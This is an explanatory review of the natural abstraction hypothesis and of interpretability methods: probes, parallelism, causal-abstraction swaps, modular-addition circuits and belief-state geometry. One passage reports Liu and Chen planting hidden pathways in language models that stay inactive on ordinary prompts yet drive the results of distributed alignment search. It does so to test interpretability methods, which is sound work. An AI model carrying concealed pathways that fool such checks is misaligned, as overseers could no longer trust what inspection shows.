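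Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks in 2024 applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. People who simulate fluids at several scales have to choose summary statistics for the small-scale motion and write code for each level by hand. Ideally, the theory would make it possible to find those statistics automatically and build a simulator with a much better trade-off between accuracy and computing time. By the end of 2024, the project had produced no notable results. Fluid simulation has a big advantage over image editing as a test of the theory, because researchers can score the statistics numerically against a detailed simulation instead of asking people whether an edit feels natural.

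### A proposed test on handwritten digits

Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched a more systematic experiment in 2023, also using MNIST. They proposed searching separately for a small latent that makes the pixels independent and for information that survives repeated resampling, then checking whether the two agree.

The first half starts with a density model, a network trained to estimate the probability of any image X. Once the model produces realistic digits, the researcher freezes it and trains a second network to compute a latent Λ(X). At the start, Λ is a copy of the image, which determines every pixel, so the pixels are trivially independent given Λ. Training then reduces the entropy H(Λ), with a penalty whenever a pixel shares information with the other pixels given Λ. The result should be the smallest latent that makes the pixels independent.

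The optimistic prediction is that Λ will keep the identity of the digit and the style of the handwriting, and little else. Someone who sees half of an image can often guess the digit, and therefore the rest of the image, but they learn much less from that half if they already know the digit is a six in a particular style. As a further check, the researcher can repeat the procedure using only sixes, in which case Λ should contain information about style but not identity.

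For the second half, the researcher trains a model to predict each pixel from all the others, then redraws an image's pixels one at a time for many rounds. If identity and style are redundant, the process should end with an idealised version of the same digit in the same style, or move between several such versions. Ideally, the information that remains would match Λ exactly.

Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a long list of problems with their own idea:

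- The images do not include the writer's intention or style as variables, so the data lack the causal structure that the telephone theorem needs.
- The density model may assign high probability to images that don't look like digits, and the redundancy in the model may then differ from the redundancy in real digits.
- The training involves 784 penalty terms, one per pixel, and may be intractable or simply work badly.
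- The final Λ may not be the smallest possible latent. A researcher could train rivals to check, but there is no principled way to list enough of them.
- Λ may encode identity and style in a scrambled form, making it hard to distinguish an uninterpretable latent from one that is merely difficult to read.

They recommended treating the proposal as inspiration for an experiment, since it was not ready to run.

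Larger patches would also suit the theory better as parts than single pixels do. Even when we know that the image is a slanted six, neighbouring pixels tend to be dark together because the same pen stroke covers both. To make all the pixels independent, Λ would have to record roughly where each stroke runs, which is most of the image. And a single pixel reveals very little about which digit it belongs to, so the digit's identity is not redundant at that scale.

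The redrawing also needs a stopping rule, because if the density model gives every image a nonzero probability, a six will eventually turn into a zero. In the same way, repeated redrawing eventually erases a bit that two noisy copies share. A more useful measure is how long a digit's identity and style last compared with other details.

### The dispute over missing experiments

In the same review, Chan, Lang and Jenner called it worrying that a hypothesis Wentworth regarded as mostly empirical had undergone no major test almost two years after he announced the project. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. The reviewers thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks learn similar concepts, and doubted that Wentworth's theory was much closer to a major test than before. Wentworth himself wrote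 in the 2022 update that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice are a "potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality", although he thought the discrepancy was still small.

Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to learn which version of the theory was right, and was not yet trying to produce evidence that would convince outsiders. It was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing for the details he was still working out. He liked the MNIST proposal and said he had run relatively simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer.

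The Game of Life attempt somewhat supports this reply, because a failed calculation is hard to interpret when the definition is also in doubt. But the same argument could justify postponing a decisive test indefinitely, and other researchers cannot assess checks that nobody has written up. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update compared his approach to that of the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory.

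Researchers also disagree about which networks to test. Wentworth and Lorell prefer image generators to language models, and in the 2024 update Wentworth calls the field's focus on language models a mistake because he wants to learn about patterns in the physical world. A statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" has a complicated connection to actual humans and dogs, while a relationship between the human and dog parts of an image reflects more directly where humans and dogs tend to be.

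Several commenters disagreed. One said that an image is a messy grid of coloured pixels showing a scene from one angle, whereas text is cleaner and maps more naturally onto concepts we understand. Wentworth answered that the processing from pixels to "chair" is one of the main things researchers need to understand. Another commenter argued that questions such as when networks become modular probably have similar answers in any realistic domain, so the choice between images and text matters little for most current interpretability work.

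Wentworth's preference makes the most sense for testing human-compatibility. People divide the world into concepts before they write about it, so a language model that has the concept of a tree may have learned it from our vocabulary. A network trained on images gets less of this help, though people still choose what to photograph.

### Physical systems first or networks first

The 2025 update describes the achievements and gaps of the territory-first and mind-first approaches. In the territory-first approach, natural latents can sometimes divide a high-level description into parts, for example by separating an electronic circuit into wires and transistors. They may also identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but they provide little information about the law itself.

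Another gap is that nobody knows how to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary. An image editor needs this step because after someone moves a head in a picture, the program must produce new pixels that fit the rest of the image.

Wentworth also wants to explain why so many technical descriptions take the form of boxes joined by lines. One commenter suggested that this is partly because people can only keep track of so much. We have no diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If our high-level descriptions are simple partly because of this human limit, that would weaken the case that other learners must share them.

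Other researchers have run experiments close to the territory-first kind to automate the discovery of physical laws. Lemos, Jeffrey, Cranmer and colleagues (2022) trained a network on thirty years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and major moons, and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from the network. They had built Newton's second and third laws into the method, along with the symmetries of space. AI-Newton, a system by Fang, Jian, Li and Ma (2025), started without the concepts of mass, energy or force. From 46 simulated mechanics experiments, it recovered variables corresponding to them, as well as Newton's second law and the conservation of energy. This is encouraging for human-compatibility, but the system searched for concepts that made its laws simpler and more general, and its designers decided what counted as a plausible concept. The designers did not test for mediation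 or redundancy.

A mind-first researcher would look for general rules about how networks encode patterns in their training data, then use those rules to extract abstractions from networks trained on real-world data. Wentworth expects singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of the loss, to be part of the foundation for this approach, though it does not explain how the patterns are encoded.

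A commenter objected that the basic version of this theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas real training searches only nearby settings. The commenter roughly estimated that if a solution has 1,000 internal pieces and is useless until all are in place, a local search needs a number of steps exponential in 1,000 to find it. If the network can learn it in chunks of at most 50 pieces, each of which reduces the error, the number of steps is exponential only in 50. A network could therefore miss an abstraction that suits its data perfectly, because no series of small improvements leads to it.

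## Testing whether one network holds and uses an abstract representation

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether it has learned an abstraction. The weakest tests check only whether a simple model can decode a concept from the activations. Stronger tests check whether the concept is represented the same way in different contexts, and whether the network's output depends on that representation.

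### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, the researcher runs sentences through it, records the list of activations *h* for each word, and pairs each list with the word's correct tag, such as noun or verb. While the language model's weights stay fixed, a linear probe learns a table of weights *A* and a list of offsets *b* so that the largest entry of *Ah* + *b* indicates the right tag. The researcher scores the probe by its accuracy on new sentences.

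A probe can score highly whether or not the language model has anything like the concept of a noun. The activations usually contain enough information to identify the word, and many words nearly always have the same part-of-speech tag, so the probe can do well by memorising each word's usual tag. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task.

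Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. The language model was not trained on these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

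Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. When they reduced the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy fell only to 97.2% on the real tags but to 80.6% on the random ones.

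Selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold a concept. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). One explanation is that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that random labels can't be present in the representation. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Memorising a long list of exceptions takes many bits, so this measure penalises memorisation without anyone having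 to tune the probe's size by hand.

Another control keeps the task the same but randomises the network's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper gives the example of a probe that could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from BERT, another language model, with entirely random weights. A network with random weights still preserves information about the input words, so a probe should have to perform better on the trained network than on an untrained copy. This comparison eliminated some false findings and made many other effects much smaller.

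Some results pass such checks easily. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes on small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. The probes were at least 99.97% accurate on that task. Control probes, whose labels came from the wrong sequences, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline.

Even a selective probe may read information that the network never uses. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of use in two open language models from the Pythia family. They trained probes for 12 concepts, including part of speech and named-entity type, at 19 points in training. They then measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along each probe's directions, compared this with its sensitivity along random directions,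 and subtracted the result of the same comparison for a control probe.

In the larger model, the result was positive in 90% of measurements from training step 64 onwards. The first peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. So predictions usually depended on these directions more than on the controls, but we can't tell from this what the model computed with them.

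### Training on red objects and testing on blue ones

Suppose a network receives pictures of squares and circles, some red and some blue. A probe trained on both colours might tell the shapes apart perfectly even if the network represents red squares and blue squares in unrelated ways, because the probe can use a separate cue for each colour. A stricter test, which neuroscientists call cross-condition generalisation, is to train the probe only on red shapes and test it on blue ones. If the probe still works, the cue it learned from the red shapes also distinguishes the blue ones.

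The parallelism score measures the geometry behind this. Let **u**_red be the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and define **u**_blue in the same way. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (**u**_red · **u**_blue) / (‖**u**_red‖ ‖**u**_blue‖).

α is 1 if the shape directions for red and blue objects, **u**_red and **u**_blue, point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that a probe pointing along **u**_red misclassifies the shape of blue objects at a rate of roughly Φ(−α‖**u**_blue‖/2σ), where σ is the spread of the blue representations along the probe's direction and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If ‖**u**_blue‖ is 4σ, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is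 0. The formula assumes that the researcher re-centres the probe on the blue objects, and the probe could do worse with its old threshold.

Parallelism can distinguish between rival ways of grouping the same objects, which is useful for testing the NAH because the hypothesis predicts that learning systems favour some groupings over others. For example, a linear probe can often learn the odd category "red squares and blue circles" if it trains on all four kinds of object. But moving into this category means going along **u**_red among red objects and along −**u**_blue among blue ones, so its parallelism is −α, where α is the score for shape. If shape has a perfect score of 1, the odd category has the worst possible score, −1. Like a comparison of distances, the score gives no information about individual units.

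### How parallel directions arise in training

Yang, Saxe and Latham also worked out how α changes during training in a simplified network. Let *s* be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any set of four average representations has the form

**m** + *s***a** + *c***b** + *sc***d**,

where **a** depends on shape alone and **d** depends on the combination of shape and colour. The shape directions are then **u**_red = 2(**a** + **d**) and **u**_blue = 2(**a** − **d**). If **a** and **d** are perpendicular, the score is

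α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), with ν = ‖**d**‖²/‖**a**‖².

The same ratio can describe the raw inputs (νₓ) and the target outputs (νᵧ). For a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer, they proved that training ends with ν = √(νₓνᵧ) in the hidden layer. For example, with νₓ = 1 and νᵧ = 0.04, the shape directions in the inputs are perpendicular, but α in the hidden layer ends at 0.67.

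With *L* hidden layers, and a further assumption that the layers grow in step, the last one ends with

ν = νₓ^(1/(*L*+1)) νᵧ^(*L*/(*L*+1)).

In the same example, six hidden layers would bring α to 0.88. Extra depth helps whenever the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

This end point is the same for any non-zero starting weights, so different seeds eventually agree, as the convergence claim requires. The path to it depends on the starting weights. If they are small, and the inputs and targets favour shape overall, α rises close to 1 before falling back, and it can stay near 1 for a very long time. Two networks that stop training early could therefore have different scores, even though they would agree with enough training.

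The choice of non-linear function matters too. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks with a single hidden layer, two common kinds of non-linearity can't increase a positive α and generally reduce it. They also found that if the targets label shape and colour separately, so that νᵧ is 0, a linear network ends with α = 1 for any finite νₓ. A ReLU network, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1, in the balanced case they solved. As νₓ grows without limit, its α approaches −1. The same data can therefore produce an abstract representation of shape in one architecture but not in another.

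Realistic networks broadly followed the theory. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks on computer-generated pictures of 3D objects, with 20 seeds per setting. Final α was higher in deeper networks and in later layers, while larger starting weights lowered the peak. To test the result about non-linearities, they removed the non-linear function from one block of DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, just before the layer they were measuring. At every layer, this either raised α for shape or left it unchanged.

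These experiments don't show that shape is a concept networks learn naturally, without separate labels for shape and colour. The designer chose to label the two separately, and in the linear theory that choice alone guarantees perfect parallelism. Evidence from networks trained without such labels is more informative.

### The same concept in different languages

A similar test uses words from two languages, since "man" and "hombre" look almost nothing alike. If a language model separates meaning from language, the step from "man" to "hombre" should point in the same direction as the step from "woman" to "mujer". When the two steps also have the same length, the four words form a parallelogram, so the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "hombre" to "mujer". A gender probe trained on English words should then work on Spanish ones.

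Yang and colleagues measured parallelism for 18 such bilingual concepts, including English–Spanish, in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model. Each concept had 80 word pairs. Removing the non-linear function before the final layer raised the parallelism score for all 18. A linear probe's accuracy on new cases improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The experiment supports their theory about non-linearities but is weaker evidence about the NAH. People chose the word pairs, and the parallel directions represent the difference between two languages, which is only indirect evidence of a shared representation of meaning.

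A more direct approach is to look for single features that respond to one concept in several languages, or in both prose and computer code. Researchers often extract candidate features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Names, numbers and loanwords can look the same in two languages, so a convincing test needs translations that have none of these in common. It also needs an untrained network for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that SAEs find features that look interpretable even in language models with random weights.

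### Removing a concept and swapping its value

A network may not rely on a concept even if the concept can be reliably read from its activations. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested whether concepts could be read from vision models and whether the same models relied on them. Their pictures belonged to 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Probes for concepts such as "horizontal" worked on combinations that were not in the probes' training data, and removing one concept from the representation left the others readable.

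The models failed the causal test. If a model uses "horizontal" to recognise a class, erasing that concept should reduce its accuracy on the class to chance, which did not reliably happen. But Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent linear direction for each concept, so a model could have relied on information about the concept that remained. *Refit the Probe* argues more generally that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs a concept.

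Swapping a concept's value tests a more specific prediction than erasing the concept. The researcher first writes a high-level model, a short algorithm that might describe what the network does. For example, a network might receive two pairs of objects and have to output "yes" if both pairs contain matching objects or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes *L*, whether the left pair matches, and *R*, whether the right pair matches, and outputs "yes" if *L* = *R*.

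In the base input, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". In the source input, the left pair doesn't match. The researcher runs the network on both, copies the activations that supposedly hold *L* from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. In the algorithm, *L* and *R* are now both false, so the network should switch to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. If it is high over many inputs and for every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

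The variable *L* may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. The method trains the rotation so that swapping a few of the new coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. On the matching task, the search for separate groups of units corresponding to *L* and *R* failed, but a rotation revealed both variables.

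Swaps can also mislead by creating activations that never occur naturally. Suppose a network's activations for some class fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from one point on the edge and the second from another can give a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such unnatural activations with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. They are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but they can also activate a pathway that the network never normally uses and still produce the expected answer.

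Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then ran distributed alignment search on these models. When the pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the method's successes on a pronoun task came mostly through the pathways.

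The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on units outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search away from the directions that carried the information. Their detector was unreliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, so the low figures don't rule out the problem.

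### When the map can fit anything

A rotation is a restrictive way to map a network onto an algorithm, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

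The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each input produces a distinct activation pattern in every layer, and that for each output, every layer has some pattern that produces it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its pattern, look up the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value in chosen coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map must return a pattern that makes the network give the predicted output, and the assumptions ensure that such a pattern exists. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network as little more than a record of the input.

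The experiments go further than the theorem, because they found matches even in networks that could not do the task. On the matching task, a complex map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. Another experiment tested Pythia models on sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". The candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. A non-linear map matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map could achieve a near-perfect match at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

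As with natural latents, a translation can exist without being simple, so a successful match is evidence about the network only if we limit what the map can do.

Researchers usually limit the map to rotations, and there is some support for this choice. In the Pythia experiments, interchange accuracy followed the model's actual performance much more closely with linear maps than with non-linear ones. Yet even with linear maps it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task itself. A linear map could also miss a real variable. For instance, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly non-linear way. Allowing more complex maps may therefore reveal real variables or produce false ones. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their title, and they know of no principled way to choose the limit.

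*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a paper led by Thomas Icard, who helped develop distributed alignment search, accepts the theorem while discussing more broadly what it means for a system to implement a computation. It compares the theorem to earlier arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. The paper keeps a permissive definition of implementation but denies that every implementation explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by computing *L* and *R*, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map that uses the system's own way of encoding things gives us reason to expect this, but an arbitrary map does not.

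Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this answer. Their non-linear map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Testing on held-out examples therefore isn't enough unless they differ substantially from the training examples. The generalisation test also doesn't let us decide in advance which maps to allow, and Icard and his co-authors expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of system and task.

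*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) more modestly looks for the inputs on which a proposed algorithm fits the network almost perfectly. This can show where an explanation fails, which can't be seen from average accuracy alone. Researchers must still propose the algorithm, and the paper's experiments mostly concern algorithms with a single variable.

### From one network to others

A selective probe can show that a concept is easy to read from a network, and parallelism can show that its geometry is the same across contexts. Swaps that succeed on new inputs with a restricted map can show that the network uses the concept in its computation. Each result applies to only one set of weights. On the matching task, one network might compute *L* and *R* separately, while another computes only *L* and combines it directly with the last two objects. Both could answer every question correctly, but swapping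 *R* would work only in the first. Even within one network, the match may not be unique, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can align the same network with the same high-level model.

Researchers test for concepts such as shape or part of speech because people already have words for them. A network that passes may also represent many groupings that nobody thought to test, so a positive result can't show that networks learn their abstractions from a small, discrete set, as claim 1b requires. To test convergence, researchers would have to repeat the same measurement across different seeds, architectures and datasets, with the same limits on the probe or map. They would also have to include rival concepts that should fail the test if the hypothesis is true.

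## Networks trained on tasks whose correct abstraction is known

Probes and swaps are easier to interpret when the researcher knows in advance what the network should have learned. One way to ensure this is to choose a rule and generate all the training data from it. The researcher can then check the trained network against the rule, and easily repeat the experiment with new seeds and architectures. This is close to the experiment Wentworth proposed in 2021 to test convergence. However, a rule usually has several equivalent descriptions, and many disputes about these experiments concern which description a network has learned and how much that matters.

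### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With modulus 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In a typical experiment, the network receives two numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1, for a fixed *p* such as 59 or 113, and must choose their sum modulo *p* from the *p* possible answers. Each number is given as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network has to learn a useful list of activations for each number, called its embedding.

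Trained networks tend to place the numbers around circles, a regularity for which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies. On one such circle, the number *a* has the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around before it repeats. The network can then add by using two identities from school trigonometry:

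cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Each candidate answer *c* gets the score

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).

When *p* is prime, only the right answer reaches the maximum score of 1. The wrapping needs no separate step, because adding *p* to a number rotates its angle by a whole number of full circles.

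With only one circle, the correct answer barely outscores its neighbors. For *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Networks therefore use several frequencies at once. Different wrong answers score highly at each frequency, so only the correct answer scores highly at all of them.

### One family of algorithms with different members

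Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, showed that this method is a special case of a more general one. Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of operations, such as rotations, any two of which combine into another operation in the set. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. One can stand in for each operation *g* with a matrix ρ(*g*), chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining operations. (Mathematicians call such a family of matrices a representation, but this sense of the word is unrelated to a network's activations.) The general algorithm has three steps:

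1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. Score each candidate *c* by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the operation that undoes *c*. If *c* = *ab*, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), as before.

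Each finite group has a limited number of basic matrix families that combine to form all the others. For S₅, the simplest useful one is "sign", which assigns each rearrangement a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, called "standard", uses 4-by-4 matrices. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the scores from these two families explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Keeping only that part of the outputs cut the loss by 70%. Removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.6, which is worse than random guessing. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 worked with only the standard family, 7 worked with only sign, and 2 were always off.

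They then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and found the same general algorithm every time. The components varied, however. Across 50 seeds on S₅, networks learned different matrix families and different numbers of them, most often two. Sign consistently came early in training, but the order of the others was not fixed. Transformers used fewer families than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. (A transformer is the architecture behind most language models. It has an attention step that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others.)

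Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for "weak universality", meaning shared principles, and against "strong universality", meaning the same features and circuits in every network. *Natural Abstractions*, which Chan co-wrote, also lists the result as evidence against strong feature universality. The result still fits claims 1a and 1b of the NAH fairly well, since they require only that networks draw subsets from one discrete set. But in this case the mathematics of groups supplies the discrete set, and we have no comparable theorem for trees or friendship.

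Even the shared algorithm is disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism based on cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to third place". Both accounts can fit the same activations, because anything that depends only on where one object ends up is a weighted sum of entries in the standard matrices, plus a constant. A high share of explained variance therefore can't establish which account is right.

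### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers that added numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other always gave both inputs equal weight, so its attention step could only add their embeddings. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two then used different algorithms.

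The network with ordinary attention seemed to follow the trigonometric identities above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It multiplies coordinates, and the result is a point on the edge of the circle at the angle of the sum. The equal-attention network followed what they call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings:

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*, sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

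All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is nearest to, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily, instead of multiplication. The final score is

|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The first factor makes some sums hard. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so the midpoint of each pair is at the centre even though the sums are different.

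The outputs matched these predictions. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary network got 100% with three. When they varied network width and attention strength, they found sharp transitions between the two algorithms, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Convergence on mechanisms looks unlikely in general, since networks can differ this much even on such a small task.

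McCracken and colleagues later narrowed the gap by finding that, in both kinds of network, the input to each first-layer unit is close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. An active unit indicates that the answer lies on a particular arc of that frequency's circle. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but arcs at several frequencies can still narrow the candidates down to one.

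They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. For a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score, their formula gives 5 randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus of 59, and only 7 for a modulus of 590. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings were an exception, as they learn every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59).

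In this account, two networks are "the same" if both are instances of one template, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. A loose enough template would match any two networks, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. This template is more informative because it predicts single-frequency units and a logarithmic count, either of which could have proved false.

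Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, used a geometric standard instead. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and examined the shape that all the pairs (*a*, *b*) form in each group's inputs. For two-wave units, they proved that this shape depends on the waves' offsets. If each unit's two waves have the same offset, the points fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the offsets are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A true Clock would produce only the edge of a circle.

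They then examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. Architecture still had some effect, because networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced the torus. They count the disc and the torus as one class of shapes because the disc is a flattened torus.

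This shows that the networks share geometry in one layer, but not that they share a full mechanism. Later layers could treat the same disc quite differently. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little each network's correct outputs depended on *a* − *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means no dependence, and the two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

### Belief states

Most prediction, unlike modular addition, involves uncertainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after any sequence.

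Their introductory example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching midway doesn't know which of the three steps comes next, and can only assign a probability to each. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. Suppose η is the current list of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the chance of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief state is

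η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, start with ⅓ for each step and suppose the first bit is 1. It can't be the fixed 0. It could be the fixed 1, with weight ⅓, or a random bit that happened to be 1, with weight ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. The next step is therefore twice as likely to be the random bit as the fixed 0. The same calculation gives seven possible belief states:

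| Shortest sequence seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty and the centre is the starting point. Three of the belief states give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. For example, the observer knows after 01 that the bit after next will be 0, but does not know this after 10. A network trained only to predict the next symbol must still distinguish these states, because the difference affects its later predictions.

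The main experiment used a different three-state process, called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer to the correct belief states. The fractal appeared in the map's output and became clearer as training went on. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

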